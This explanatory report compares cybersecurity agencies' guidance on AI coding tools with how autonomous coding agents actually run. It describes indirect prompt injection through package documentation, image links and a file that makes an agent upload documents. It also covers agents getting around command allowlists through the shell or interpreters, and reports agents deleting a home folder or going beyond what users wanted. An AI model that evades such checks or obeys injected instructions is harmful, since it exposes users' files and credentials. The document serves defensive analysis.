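# How government cybersecurity guidance lags behind autonomous coding agents

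## From code suggestions to agents that act on their own

Autonomous coding agents are AI systems that carry out software tasks by themselves. Given a bug to fix or a feature to add, they search the code, run commands, edit files and submit the result. They came into wide use in 2025. Government cybersecurity agencies had begun to publish advice on AI coding tools slightly earlier, when the typical tool was a coding assistant, which suggested code for a developer to read and accept or reject. France's and Germany's agencies issued one such document, *AI Coding Assistants* (the Franco-German guidance), on 4 October 2024. Advice for assistants can rely on the developer's review, because a suggestion has no effect until somebody accepts it and runs it, whereas a coding agent can act without waiting for approval.

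Coding assistants and agents may use the same underlying model, but the software around it differs. An assistant only displays the model's text in an editor or chat window, while an agent treats some of that text as requests for action and carries them out. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), a study of the fixes that follow agents' work, uses Li and colleagues' description of the change from "human-authored, agent-assisted" to "agent-authored, human-reviewed" software.

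### The agent loop

Engineers call the core of such a system the agent loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The surrounding software, or harness, first assembles a prompt. The prompt contains general instructions, a list of available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions from the user or the project, and finally the user's request. The harness sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request such as "run this command in this folder". If the model returns a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call, and control then returns to the user.

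A model by itself only emits text, so it affects the outside world only when the harness executes a call. That makes execution the natural place for a security control. The harness can show an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow the action, or run the command in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files, credentials and network addresses a program can reach.

The other feature is a single growing prompt that collects everything the agent reads, including the user's request, the project's files, the output of commands and the text of bug reports. Codex labels messages with roles that indicate how much weight each should carry, but the model still takes in the whole prompt at once. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and exhaust the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle in one query. Harnesses then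 replace the older material with a summary. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the manual for a rival agent, warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation can get lost this way. A developer who types "leave the payments code alone" at the start of a long task can't be sure it will still be in the prompt at the end, so Anthropic recommends putting lasting rules in a file.

What an agent can access depends on where it runs. On a developer's own machine, Claude Code can by default use any command the developer could, such as build tools, package managers, system utilities, and scripts. Anthropic contrasts this with inline assistants, which can access only the current file.

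### A bug report, overnight

Suppose a small company runs a web service for booking appointments. A customer nobody at the company knows files a bug report in the public repository, which holds the service's code and its history. According to the report, bookings made close to midnight appear on the wrong day. At six in the evening, a developer assigns the report to a coding agent and goes home.

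The agent boots a virtual machine, copies the repository onto it, and reads the report, the comments beneath it and the relevant code. The likely cause is a mistake with time zones. The agent installs a time zone package, which adds a dependency, outside software that the project now needs to run. It edits the booking code and runs the tests. Two fail, so it keeps editing until they pass. It then opens a pull request, a proposed change that goes to a reviewer before anyone merges it into the main code. The developer finds the pull request the next morning.

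The sequence follows the one that GitHub, the largest host of code repositories, described when it launched its own agent. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) put a typical task at between one and 30 minutes, so the agent could well finish before the developer gets home. The run is still unattended, because nobody approves the steps.

Four of the agent's actions took over a place where a person stood in 2024:

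| What the agent does | Where a person stood in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Reads a report written by a stranger | The developer read the report first, worked out what it asked for, and chose what to paste into the assistant |
| Installs a package | The assistant might suggest a package, but the developer typed the install command and could look the package up beforehand |
| Runs commands, including the tests | The developer ran them in a terminal and watched the output |
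| Opens a pull request | The developer submitted the change under their own name, having at least had the chance to read it |

In 2024, each of the four gave somebody a chance to notice that something looked odd, though a careless developer could have approved them all without checking, and many probably did. In the overnight run, the first such chance is the morning review, after the agent has already read the stranger's text, downloaded the package and executed code from both the package and the repository.

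### From completion to agents

GitHub Copilot, the first widely used coding assistant, completed code while the developer typed. It ran on a 2021 OpenAI model that was also named Codex, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *The Return of Codex AI* (2025). Chat came next, letting the developer describe a problem in words and get back a block of code to copy or apply. In "agent mode", which followed, the tool worked through several steps inside the developer's editor. Later agents worked in the background on a cloud machine.

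Agents did exist before 2025, at the margin. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million code repositories for their traces. They found projects using an agent called Aider from June 2024 and commits (saved changes to a repository) by another, OpenHands, from August 2024. Up to December of that year Aider's footprint came to 355 developers and about 25,000 commits. The large companies then arrived almost together:

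- On 24 February 2025 Anthropic released Claude Code as a limited research preview. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* described a command-line tool that could edit files, run tests and push code to GitHub, "keeping you in the loop at every step". The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, logged the release that day.
- In April 2025 OpenAI launched Codex CLI, which runs in a developer's terminal. On 16 May it followed with the cloud version of Codex, which handles many tasks in parallel, as OpenAI announced.
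- On 19 May 2025 GitHub (2025) opened its Copilot coding agent to paying customers in public preview. A developer could now assign a bug report to it as if to a colleague.
- On 20 May 2025 Google put its agent Jules into public beta. Korevec (2025), in *Build with Jules, your asynchronous coding agent*, introduced it as "not a co-pilot, not a code-completion sidekick". Jules left beta on 6 August, by which time it had made over 140,000 public commits, according to Google's *Jules is out of beta!* (2025).
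- On 22 May 2025, the date of the launch event that Willison (2025), in *Live blog*, covered, Anthropic made Claude Code generally available. Anthropic's *Claude 4* added background tasks, which run on GitHub's automation service with no terminal open.

Four companies released background agents within one week in May 2025, less than eight months after the Franco-German guidance came out. They kept human review. OpenAI told users that it "remains essential" to review all agent-generated code before integration and execution, and it disabled internet access while Codex worked. GitHub let its agent push only to branches (separate lines of work) that the agent had created, and barred the developer who requested a change from approving it. GitHub also held back the CI pipeline, the automated jobs that build, test and sometimes deploy code, until a person gave approval. By 3 June, 18 days after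 launch, OpenAI had relaxed its restriction by letting users turn on internet access.

### How much agents write, and how often alone

GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), says that more than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub in September 2026 began with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026) gives the September count as 110 million, roughly six times March's. People may have edited these drafts heavily afterwards, so the figures don't show how many changes went through without careful review.

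Researchers who look for traces of agents in repositories get lower numbers, and find far more adoption in new projects than in old ones. *Agentic Much?* (2026) examined 128,018 GitHub projects and estimated that between 22% and 29% had adopted coding agents by 21 February 2026. A companion study, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), applied the same method to about 12,800 projects created after August 2025. It found traces of agents in about 72% of them, compared with 26% of the older projects in an updated count. Both samples exclude very small projects and those with almost no following, so they provide little evidence about hobby code or private company repositories.

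The agents' share is smaller still when measured by commits. Within projects that had at least one commit attributable to AI, Khosravani and Mockus found that such commits made up 1.6% of all non-bot activity in December 2025 and 6.7% three months later. That is well below GitHub's 17% of pull requests in March 2026, but the two methods detect different agents. Codex mostly delivers its work through pull requests, and its name often disappears when a maintainer merges one as a single commit. Claude Code mostly commits directly and seldom appears as the author of a pull request. Even for a single agent, the count depends heavily on the signal used. A search for Claude Code's own account name found 28,154 commits, while a search that also covered signatures in commit messages found 850,157. Such counts are best read as lower bounds, and they mix commits that an agent wrote outright with commits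 that a person wrote with an agent's help.

Evidence on how often agents run without approval is thinner, and much of it comes from one vendor. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which used data from Claude Code, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent proceed with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those with around 750 sessions. The median stretch of work, from the agent's start to its next stop, lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened slightly.

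Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise agents. Experienced users approve individual actions less often but interrupt more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers, which suggests that at least some of them are watching. This interpretation is reasonable for people sitting at a terminal, but it applies less to overnight runs, when nobody is there to interrupt, and the figures on approval and duration cover only interactive sessions. People also seem to get less involved as the work gets harder to follow. Among the agents that outside customers build on Anthropic's models, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones.

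The February figures are probably out of date too. At that time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. According to Anthropic's manual, interactive terminal sessions in current versions start in a mode where a classifier, a second automated system, reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. Users who want to approve each action themselves now have to switch this mode off.

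### The agencies and the force of their advice

A national cybersecurity agency defends its government's networks, warns the public about threats and advises organisations on how to protect themselves. France's agency, ANSSI, sits under the prime minister's office, and Germany's, the BSI, sits under the interior ministry. The United States divides the work among several bodies. CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, protects civilian federal networks and advises the operators of infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. The NSA, an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, is responsible for securing military and intelligence systems. NIST, part of the Commerce Department, is a standards body rather than a cybersecurity agency, but American companies tend to use its documents on secure software development.

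In Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, a cyber security centre inside the signals intelligence service issues the government's cybersecurity guidance. These countries and the United States form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and their agencies often publish jointly. Six of these agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (the joint agent guidance) on 1 May 2026.

Nearly all of this advice is voluntary for private companies. No inspector checks whether software firms follow it, and ignoring it is not in itself an offence. However, CISA can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, and some NIST standards are compulsory for federal systems.

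Voluntary advice still gains force when auditors, public buyers and companies adopt it. Auditors measure organizations against published government documents because that choice is easy to defend, and the BSI's own catalogue of security measures, IT-Grundschutz, serves as a basis for formal certification. Public buyers write agency recommendations into contracts. In 2022 the White House budget office told federal agencies to have their software suppliers sign a statement that they followed practices drawn from NIST's framework, though it has since let each agency decide whether to require one. Corporate security teams copy the recommendations into internal policy, partly to save effort and partly because, after a breach, insurers and courts may ask whether the company did what the authorities advised.

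A guidance document's assumptions also carry over into audits. If the document assumes that a developer reads every suggestion, auditors will ask whether developers review the AI's suggestions. The booking company could truthfully answer yes because of its morning review, and the auditor would have no reason to ask what the agent installed or executed the night before.

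## What the 2024 guidance assumed about coding tools

The auditor's question to the booking company comes almost directly from the Franco-German guidance. France's ANSSI (2024) published the document for managers and developers, and Germany's BSI released the same English text on the same day (*German-French recommendations for the use of AI programming assistants*, 2024). The 16-page document is probably the fullest early statement by national agencies on AI coding tools. It covers what the tools are good for, how they can leak data, produce bad code or let attackers in, and what a company can do about each risk.

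### A tool that offers alternatives

ANSSI and the BSI compared a coding assistant to a chatbot. The developer prompts the model with a description of the desired function or a skeleton of code with comments. The model returns several versions of the source code, with the one it rates most likely to be correct at the top, and the developer chooses one and adds it to the project. Developers often use the assistant through a plug-in for their code editor, and some use an ordinary chatbot instead.

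In the 2024 guidance, the model only produces text. The agencies listed uses beyond writing functions, such as finding bugs, proposing tests, explaining unfamiliar code, tidying documentation and translating code from old languages like Cobol. Nearly all of these produce something for a developer to read. This was a fair description of the market, since agents were still marginal in 2024.

The agencies also said that assistants wrote standard building blocks, such as sorting algorithms, correctly and efficiently, but that success rates fell on complex tasks and the tools were "limited in solving issues in real-world" projects with large codebases. Their evidence was SWE-bench, a benchmark that tests whether language models can resolve real bug reports and feature requests from GitHub. The booking company's time zone bug is a task of that kind. So the agencies had looked at evidence on the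 work agents now do and concluded, reasonably for mid-2024, that models weren't ready for it. Two years later, agents were drafting a large share of GitHub's pull requests.

This judgement probably shaped the security advice too. People were unlikely to leave a tool running overnight on a job it couldn't finish, so there was little reason to write rules for unattended use.

### Propose, read, act

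ANSSI and the BSI use the same sentence four times in the guidance: "Generated source code should generally be checked and reproduced by the developers." It appears in the summary, in the advice on nonexistent packages, in the advice on indirect prompt injection (hidden instructions in material the AI reads), and in the closing recommendations to developers. "Reproduced" may be a literal translation of the German *nachvollziehen*, to follow something through until one understands it, since the agencies can hardly have wanted developers to retype the code. In the passage on code quality, the agencies asked developers to review and understand what the tool generates, which supports this reading and makes the demand fairly strong.

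The repeated sentence implies a control model with three steps. The model proposes some code, a person reads it, and only then does anything happen, because the same person has to save the code, install what it needs and run it. The agencies gave the model no name and may not have thought of it as a model at all. But at least four kinds of protection depended on the person in the middle:

| What needs protecting | What the developer was to do | What would still work with nobody reading |
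|---|---|---|
| Code quality | Review the code and understand it | Automatic tests, vulnerability scanners |
| Choice of packages | Look up an unknown library's age, popularity and activity | A list of permitted packages, a sandboxed development environment |
| Resistance to injected instructions | Check the code, be wary of AI-generated links | The provider's own restrictions, such as showing images only from trusted sources |
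| Secrecy of inputs | Decide what to disclose, keep passwords and keys out | Company accounts with suitable contract terms, models hosted in-house, folders excluded from the prompt |

Developers had many flaws to catch in generated code. The agencies cited Pearce and colleagues, who found security vulnerabilities in about 40% of the programs that assistants generated. The top suggestion, which inexperienced users tend to trust, was insecure about as often. One cause was old code in the training data, from which models had learned outdated practices such as protecting passwords with MD5, a method long known to be weak. The agencies also warned that assistants name libraries that don't exist and that attackers can then register those names.

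Developers were already starting to lose control over what stayed secret. They know what they have disclosed when they paste code into a chat window, but an editor plug-in may add other files to the prompt without showing them to the developer. The agencies noticed this and asked plug-in makers to explain what could end up in the prompt and to let users exclude certain folders.

The agencies also doubted how well people would review the tools' output. In a section on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, they warned that fluent text makes people overconfident and that beginners may accept flawed code because it comes with a convincing explanation. Many developers considered the tools secure even though researchers regularly found vulnerabilities in their output, and some developers bypassed company rules to use them. The agencies feared that programmers who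 relied on AI would gradually lose the skill to review code.

The 2024 guidance aimed to make people better at checking an assistant's output. It recommended training in how to challenge an assistant's answers, and sessions in which colleagues examine a piece of AI-written code and the prompt that produced it. One of the four key recommendations in the summary was to expand quality assurance as developers' output grew. Most of this sensible advice still helps a company that reviews an agent's pull requests, but it doesn't help with anything that happens before the review.

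In the overnight run at the booking company, the three steps happen in a different order. The agent proposes a change and acts on it, and the developer reads the result in the morning. The repeated sentence doesn't forbid this, because the agencies never specified that checking must come before execution. They hardly needed to when the tool was an assistant. The company can therefore follow the wording and still lose most of the protection. Reading code after it has run can keep a flaw out of the product, but it can't undo what the code did on the machine.

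### How far the agencies saw ahead

ANSSI and the BSI gave indirect prompt injection its own section in their 2024 guidance, when many developers had never heard of it. Their definition was broad enough for agents because it covered attacks that make an AI "perform certain actions" as well as attacks that extract information.

The examples were narrower than the definition. In the main one, an attacker writes malicious instructions into a software package's documentation. The instructions enter the assistant's prompt, possibly without the developer seeing them, and the assistant then suggests a harmful command or harmful code. In another, the assistant produces a link that sends confidential data to the attacker's server when somebody opens it. Both attacks require a person to run the command or open the link, so that person has a chance to refuse.

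The 2024 guidance did mention a case in which software acts before anyone can read its output. Some chat windows display images, which the software has to fetch from a web address. An injected instruction can make the assistant write an image address containing stolen data, and the software sends that data out as soon as it tries to load the image. The agencies cited a demonstration by security researcher Johann Rehberger involving GitHub's Copilot Chat. In this case, they asked providers to restrict the software itself by limiting images to trusted sources.

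The 2024 guidance held providers "particularly responsible" for mitigating prompt injection and told users to ask what their provider had done about it. This was reasonable for a plug-in, because the provider decides how the prompt is put together and how the answer appears. The customer of a coding agent has more to decide. The booking company chose to point its agent at a stranger's report, and it may also choose which credentials the agent can use. Asking the provider about its mitigations therefore covers only part of the risk.

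The passage closest to coding agents concerns extensions, and it is about 70 words long. The agencies observed that some assistants accept extensions that can "take actions on behalf of programmers", and told employees to pay attention to their security, especially where an extension can reach internal resources such as logs and emails. They offered two measures:

- Limit the use of extensions.
- Audit and anticipate how extensions affect the development, production and CI/CD environments (CI/CD includes the CI pipeline).

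The second measure covers the right places, since a CI pipeline often has access to secrets and a mistake in production reaches customers. But the agencies didn't explain which actions an extension might safely take, when a person should approve one, or what access it should have. The advice to "limit" works when the ability to act is an optional add-on, but a coding agent is built to act. If a company limits that ability far enough, it can use the agent only as an assistant.

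Some of the strongest material for agents is in the advice on nonexistent packages, although the agencies assumed a human would be installing packages. They suggested sandboxing the development environment to contain a malicious library, such as one carrying ransomware, and keeping a list of permitted packages at companies that already restrict which ones developers may use. They also recommended a software bill of materials, an inventory of a program's components, so that a company can check later whether it used a vulnerable one. This advice applies to agents almost unchanged, since a sandbox contains a bad package equally well whether a developer or an agent typed the install command.

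The guidance gives these controls little weight. All three appear only as "possible mitigation measures" in the risk chapter, where the agencies also applied them to poisoning, meaning tampering with a model or its training data. The closing recommendations repeat the sentence about checking code but include the three controls only through a general reference to that chapter. A security manager who read only the summary and the conclusion would learn about code review, staff training and sensible contracts, but not about the controls that work without a person reading the code.

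The agencies also recommended a systematic risk analysis, including how the company manages passwords and keys, "before introducing AI tools". Companies could have caught the shift to agents if they had repeated this analysis. But agents often arrived as new features in tools that companies already had, such as GitHub Copilot's agent mode. A company that had analysed Copilot's suggestions in 2024 could easily have thought the recommendation no longer applied because it had already introduced the tool.

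### ANSSI's ban on automatic execution

Five months before the joint document, the French agency ANSSI took a stricter position on its own in *Security recommendations for a generative AI system* (2024), which came out in French on 29 April 2024 and in English that September. It covers organisations that use language models to summarise documents, search for information, run chatbots or generate code, and three of its 35 numbered recommendations are specifically about source code.

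The important one is R30, which requires organisations to:

- prohibit the automatic execution of AI-generated code in the development environment;
- prohibit the automatic commit of AI-generated code to repositories;
- build a tool that cleans up AI-generated code into the development environment;
- check that the libraries the code refers to are harmless;
- have a person regularly check the quality of the code that the AI produces for suitably demanding standard requests.

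The French text, ANSSI's *Recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative*, takes precedence over the translation. It uses the verb *proscrire*, to forbid outright, for the first two measures. R31 also strongly recommends against using AI to write complete blocks of code for critical modules, meaning those that handle cryptography, access rights or sensitive data.

R30 depends much less on careful reading than the joint guidance does. The human quality check is periodic and covers standard requests, so nobody has to study every line. ANSSI instead placed controls at the two points where generated code starts to have effects, when it runs and when it enters the repository. A person who approves code after a glance still satisfies these first two measures, but an agent that runs or commits code on its own does not, however good the code is.

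By this standard, the booking company's overnight run breaks the rules twice. When the agent runs the tests, it executes code it has just written, and it commits the result before it opens the pull request. The company might defend the test run by arguing that a disposable machine in a provider's cloud isn't its "development environment", a term ANSSI left undefined. The commit would still break the rules, because a separate branch is part of the repository.

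The stranger's bug report is also an uncontrolled input. In R27, ANSSI strongly recommended limiting or even prohibiting automatic actions by an AI system that handles such inputs, giving emails and data from the internet as examples. The agency linked this to indirect prompt injection, which it considered more of a problem when an action goes ahead without human validation. An unattended coding run carries this danger, which ANSSI described more than a year before the large companies released their background agents. R9 also forbids AI systems to carry out critical actions automatically, such as creating privileged users or deploying virtual machines, though a time zone fix would not normally involve those.

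R30's flat ban on automatic execution is clear and easy to follow as long as few people want to do what it forbids. But it sets no conditions under which automatic execution would be acceptable, so a company that has decided to use agents anyway would have to assemble its own rules from useful measures elsewhere in the guide. R26 covers approving and filtering network connections, R28 covers isolating the AI system, and R29 covers logging what it does, including calls to plug-ins. R35 calls for regular reviews of an AI tool's access rights, for example monthly, so that product updates don't change who can see what unnoticed. Those reviews would have given companies a chance to spot a new agent mode. However, ANSSI wrote these as general measures and didn't connect them to code generation.

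Oddly, the Franco-German guidance contains neither ban. It refers readers to the earlier guide for the general risks of language models and recommends checking code, but says nothing about automatic execution or commits. It gives no reason for the omission. Perhaps a ban seemed redundant because the guidance defined these tools as only offering alternatives. A developer or auditor who consulted only the document with "coding" in its title would not have found the stricter rule.

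### What has happened to the two texts since

Neither text appears to have been revised. In June 2026, ANSSI's page for the joint guidance still showed the original date and no update. The change history in ANSSI's *Security recommendations for a generative AI system* lists only version 1.0, and in August 2026 the guide's service page still gave its date as 29 April 2024. In a February threat report, ANSSI (2026) still referred readers to the guide for its security recommendations.

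ANSSI has added new documents rather than replacing the old ones. It wrote *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust*, which covers language model systems in general, with the BSI. On 30 October 2026 it published *Sécuriser un système IA agentique*, a short guide to securing agentic systems. ANSSI therefore still offers the guide that bans automatic execution and commits, two and a half years after it first appeared.

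Campus Cyber's *Guide d'implémentation des recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative* (2026) gives some idea of how much force the ban has in practice. Campus Cyber is a French cybersecurity hub, and its working group included people from Airbus, BNP Paribas and EDF. The group set out to turn each of ANSSI's 35 recommendations into concrete steps, and stated at the start that it would not deal with agents.

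For R30, the group told companies to verify all AI-generated code manually, automatically or both, by passing it through a security pipeline. If an AI tool reviews the code, its model should differ from the one that wrote it. The group's entry omits ANSSI's bans on automatic execution and automatic commits. This may well be an oversight, because the group repeated ANSSI's measures in full for several other recommendations, and under R27 it still wanted a person to validate automatic actions based on uncontrolled data where the risk justified it. But a company that followed only the R30 entry could satisfy it by running a scanner, without anyone reading the code.

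## Running commands: permissions, approval and sandboxes

Once an agent runs a command, the operating system carries it out within moments, usually long before there is a pull request to review.

### From the model's text to the operating system

Suppose the booking company's developer runs the agent on a laptop instead of a cloud machine. The model returns a tool call to run `npm test`, the command for the project's tests. The harness, an ordinary program that the developer started, opens a shell and passes it the command. A shell is a program that interprets typed commands. It inherits the developer's user account, the current folder and the environment variables, which are named settings that often include passwords and access tokens. Every program that the shell starts inherits all three.

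The operating system decides what a program may do mainly by checking whose account it runs under, so it treats the agent's command like one the developer typed. Unless something else limits it, the command can reach:

- every file the developer can open, including other projects and personal documents;
- the keys in the developer's home folder, such as those for logging in to servers and cloud accounts;
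- every network address the laptop can reach, including office systems and databases that outsiders can't see.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them do so. In one accident, an agent tried to delete a file named `~`. In the shell, an unquoted tilde means the user's home folder, so the command deleted that instead. A code reviewer would not have seen the deletion, because a pull request shows only changes to files in the repository. Of the 207 reports with actual harm or a demonstrated attack, 42% involved harm outside the project. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent. People seldom report uneventful runs, so these figures describe the accidents but not how often they happen.

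### How rules match commands

The first control is usually a check between the tool call and the shell. Anthropic says that in Claude Code's manual mode, the agent starts with read-only permissions and asks before it edits files or runs commands, except for a built-in list of harmless commands such as `ls`, which lists a folder's contents. The user can approve an action once or create a rule that allows it from then on. A set of these rules forms an allowlist.

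Rules compare the text of a command with a pattern. Zhong and colleagues compared six tools, which use different kinds of patterns. Codex matches prefixes, so a rule for `git status` covers any command that begins with those words. Claude Code, OpenCode and Cursor use wildcards, as in `git *`. Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot use regular expressions, a more exact notation for text patterns. Some tools come with more than a hundred default rules.

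Even a precise pattern matches a command's wording rather than its effect. A rule against `rm`, the standard deletion command, doesn't stop `unlink`, `find -delete` or one line of Python. The shell also lets users chain commands with `&&`, so a filter that recognises a harmless first command must also detect a destructive one after it. Zhong and colleagues counted 52 reports in which a filter failed because it checked the command's text. In another 77, the agent used the shell to get around a limit on the harness's file tools, for example by printing a file that the reading tool had blocked.

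Rules that allow interpreters leave a bigger gap. Python and Node run whatever code they receive, so a rule allowing `python *` lets an agent do practically anything the developer's account can do, including deleting files, opening network connections and running other commands. Build tools have the same weakness, though less obviously. `make test` runs whatever the project's Makefile lists under "test", and `npm run build` runs a line from another project file. Coding agents edit such files as part of their job. A rule allowing `make test` looks narrow, but an agent that can edit the Makefile can use it to run any command it writes there.

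Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026. It says 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules allowing interpreters, but doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of users with rules. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says the company's newer approval system ignores rules for blanket shell access, interpreters and package managers' run commands, and acknowledges that any list of such dangerous rules will be incomplete.

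A person reading the prompt is limited in much the same way as the filter. `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises everything in a script whose contents the prompt doesn't show.

### Approval fatigue

Approval prompts work only if people read them, and people read fewer as the prompts pile up. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approved 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence that users weren't reading, since most commands are safe and should be approved. The same users' rejection of 39% of Claude Code's plans is stronger evidence, because it suggests that they object when a question seems worth their time.

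Anthropic also ran an experiment in which a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Developers at work may refuse more often, since the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published to justify replacing manual approval with its own product. Still, the decline within sessions is what one would expect from fatigue.

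Independent survey data support this. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven kinds of agent action without close review. For at least one kind, 64% answered "often" or "very often". The figure was 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files, and 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Knowing the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the exact percentages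 are less reliable than the general pattern.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115 more. It warns tool makers against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because people may only be approving out of fatigue. That is a problem for the "don't ask again" button, which makes such an approval permanent. The paper also cites an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. The participants had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

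Other developers switch off the approval prompts. By Anthropic's count, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permissions. The security company UpGuard (2026) examined more than 18,000 agent configuration files in public GitHub repositories and concluded that one in five developers let agents take high-risk actions without oversight.

### An illustrative example: 200 prompts a day

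Take a developer who answers *N* = 200 prompts a day. Let *h* be the share of prompts that are harmful, *u* the share that the developer approves unread, and *c* the chance of catching a harmful command by reading it. The expected number of harmful commands let through each day is

*N* × *h* × [*u* + (1 − *u*) × (1 − *c*)].

The first term in the brackets covers commands approved unread, and the second covers those that the developer reads but misjudges. Assume that one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and that a developer who reads a harmful command catches it nine times in ten. Both numbers are invented. With 220 working days in a year, the results are:

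| How the developer handles prompts | Harmful commands let through per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Reads every prompt | 0.020 | 4 |
| Approves half unread | 0.110 | 24 |
| Approves 85% unread | 0.173 | 38 |
| Switches prompts off | 0.200 | 44 |

In the 85% row, the developer catches 13.5% of harmful commands, almost exactly the share that Anthropic's testers caught. That developer answers 44,000 prompts a year and stops about six of 44 harmful commands. If harmful commands are ten times rarer, both of those counts fall to a tenth, but the developer still stops the same small share. Reading every prompt would work much better, but at 20 seconds each it would take more than an hour a day.

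### Handing approval to a second model

By default, Claude Code now leaves most of the job of approving commands to a classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of commands, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. A fast first stage flags anything doubtful, and a slower second stage checks those actions again. In Anthropic's March 2026 tests, the full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, usually because it identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. In the August experiment, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw.

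On these figures, the classifier does much better than a tired human reviewer. It may do worse than a careful one, and Anthropic still recommends that people review actions themselves when the agent is changing important production systems (those that serve real customers).

During an unattended run, though, nobody is there to check commands carefully. With the developer at home, an approval prompt either halts the work until morning or never appears because somebody approved that kind of action in advance. The booking company's overnight run therefore depends on its permission rules, perhaps a classifier, and any limits on commands once they start.

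### What a sandbox limits

A sandbox sets those limits without needing anyone's attention. In an operating-system sandbox, the harness starts each command under restrictions that the kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces. A forbidden write fails whether it comes from `rm`, a Python script or a program that the script started. This closes much of the gap that interpreters leave in an allowlist, because the kernel checks what a program tries to do, not how the command is worded. Cursor's developers chose sandboxing over increasingly detailed allowlists, as Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* explains.

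Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes the defaults for Claude Code's sandbox. Commands can write only inside the current project folder and can reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each requested domain against a list. Both limits are necessary because a program with open network access could send out any key it can read, and one with open file access could tamper with the system to get a connection. However, commands can read nearly the whole computer unless the user blocks particular folders, so a developer who switches the sandbox on and changes nothing else may leave login keys readable.

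Stronger variants put more between the agent and the machine:

| Variant | How it separates the agent | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restriction | The computer's own kernel refuses certain file and network requests | Readable files, and any part of the harness that runs outside the restriction |
| Container | The agent gets its own view of files and network but shares the computer's kernel | Folders and tokens that the user passes in, and flaws in the shared kernel |
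| Virtual machine | The agent gets a separate operating system with its own kernel | Folders that the user shares with it, and outside services that its credentials open |

The first row matters for overnight work. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* warns that Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands, while its file tools and any connected outside tools run directly on the computer. Anthropic therefore considers the sandbox insufficient by itself for fully unattended runs and recommends a container, a virtual machine or a wrapper that restricts the whole agent.

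Sandboxes can also get in the way of legitimate work. In 41 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the sandbox didn't suit the job, for example because it blocked a test suite or a build. Harnesses then often offer to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox, and repeated offers lead users to turn the protection off. Claude Code also runs commands without its sandbox by default, after showing a warning, if the sandbox can't start, for instance because a component is missing. Administrators can disable both fallbacks if they know about them. Virtual machines take longer to start, and a company's security software usually can't see inside them.

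Where a sandbox is suitable, the agent asks for permission much less often. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports 84% fewer permission prompts with Claude Code's sandbox. But three of the six tools in Zhong and colleagues' comparison (Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot) left the sandbox off unless the user chose it, and OpenCode had none. Codex and Cursor turned it on by default, with a fallback. Zed, a code editor, now also sandboxes its agent's terminal by default. It is harder to establish how many developers work in a sandbox. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 53% said they restricted their agents' access, but that may not have meant using a sandbox.

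A sandbox doesn't prevent mistakes within its limits, so an agent that can write to the project can also delete it. A permitted domain can also allow more than it seems to. Anthropic's office agent, Cowork, has to contact Anthropic's servers, and one outside report showed that hidden instructions in a file could make it upload a user's documents to a stranger's account on those servers. The proxy let the traffic through because the address was on the list of permitted domains.

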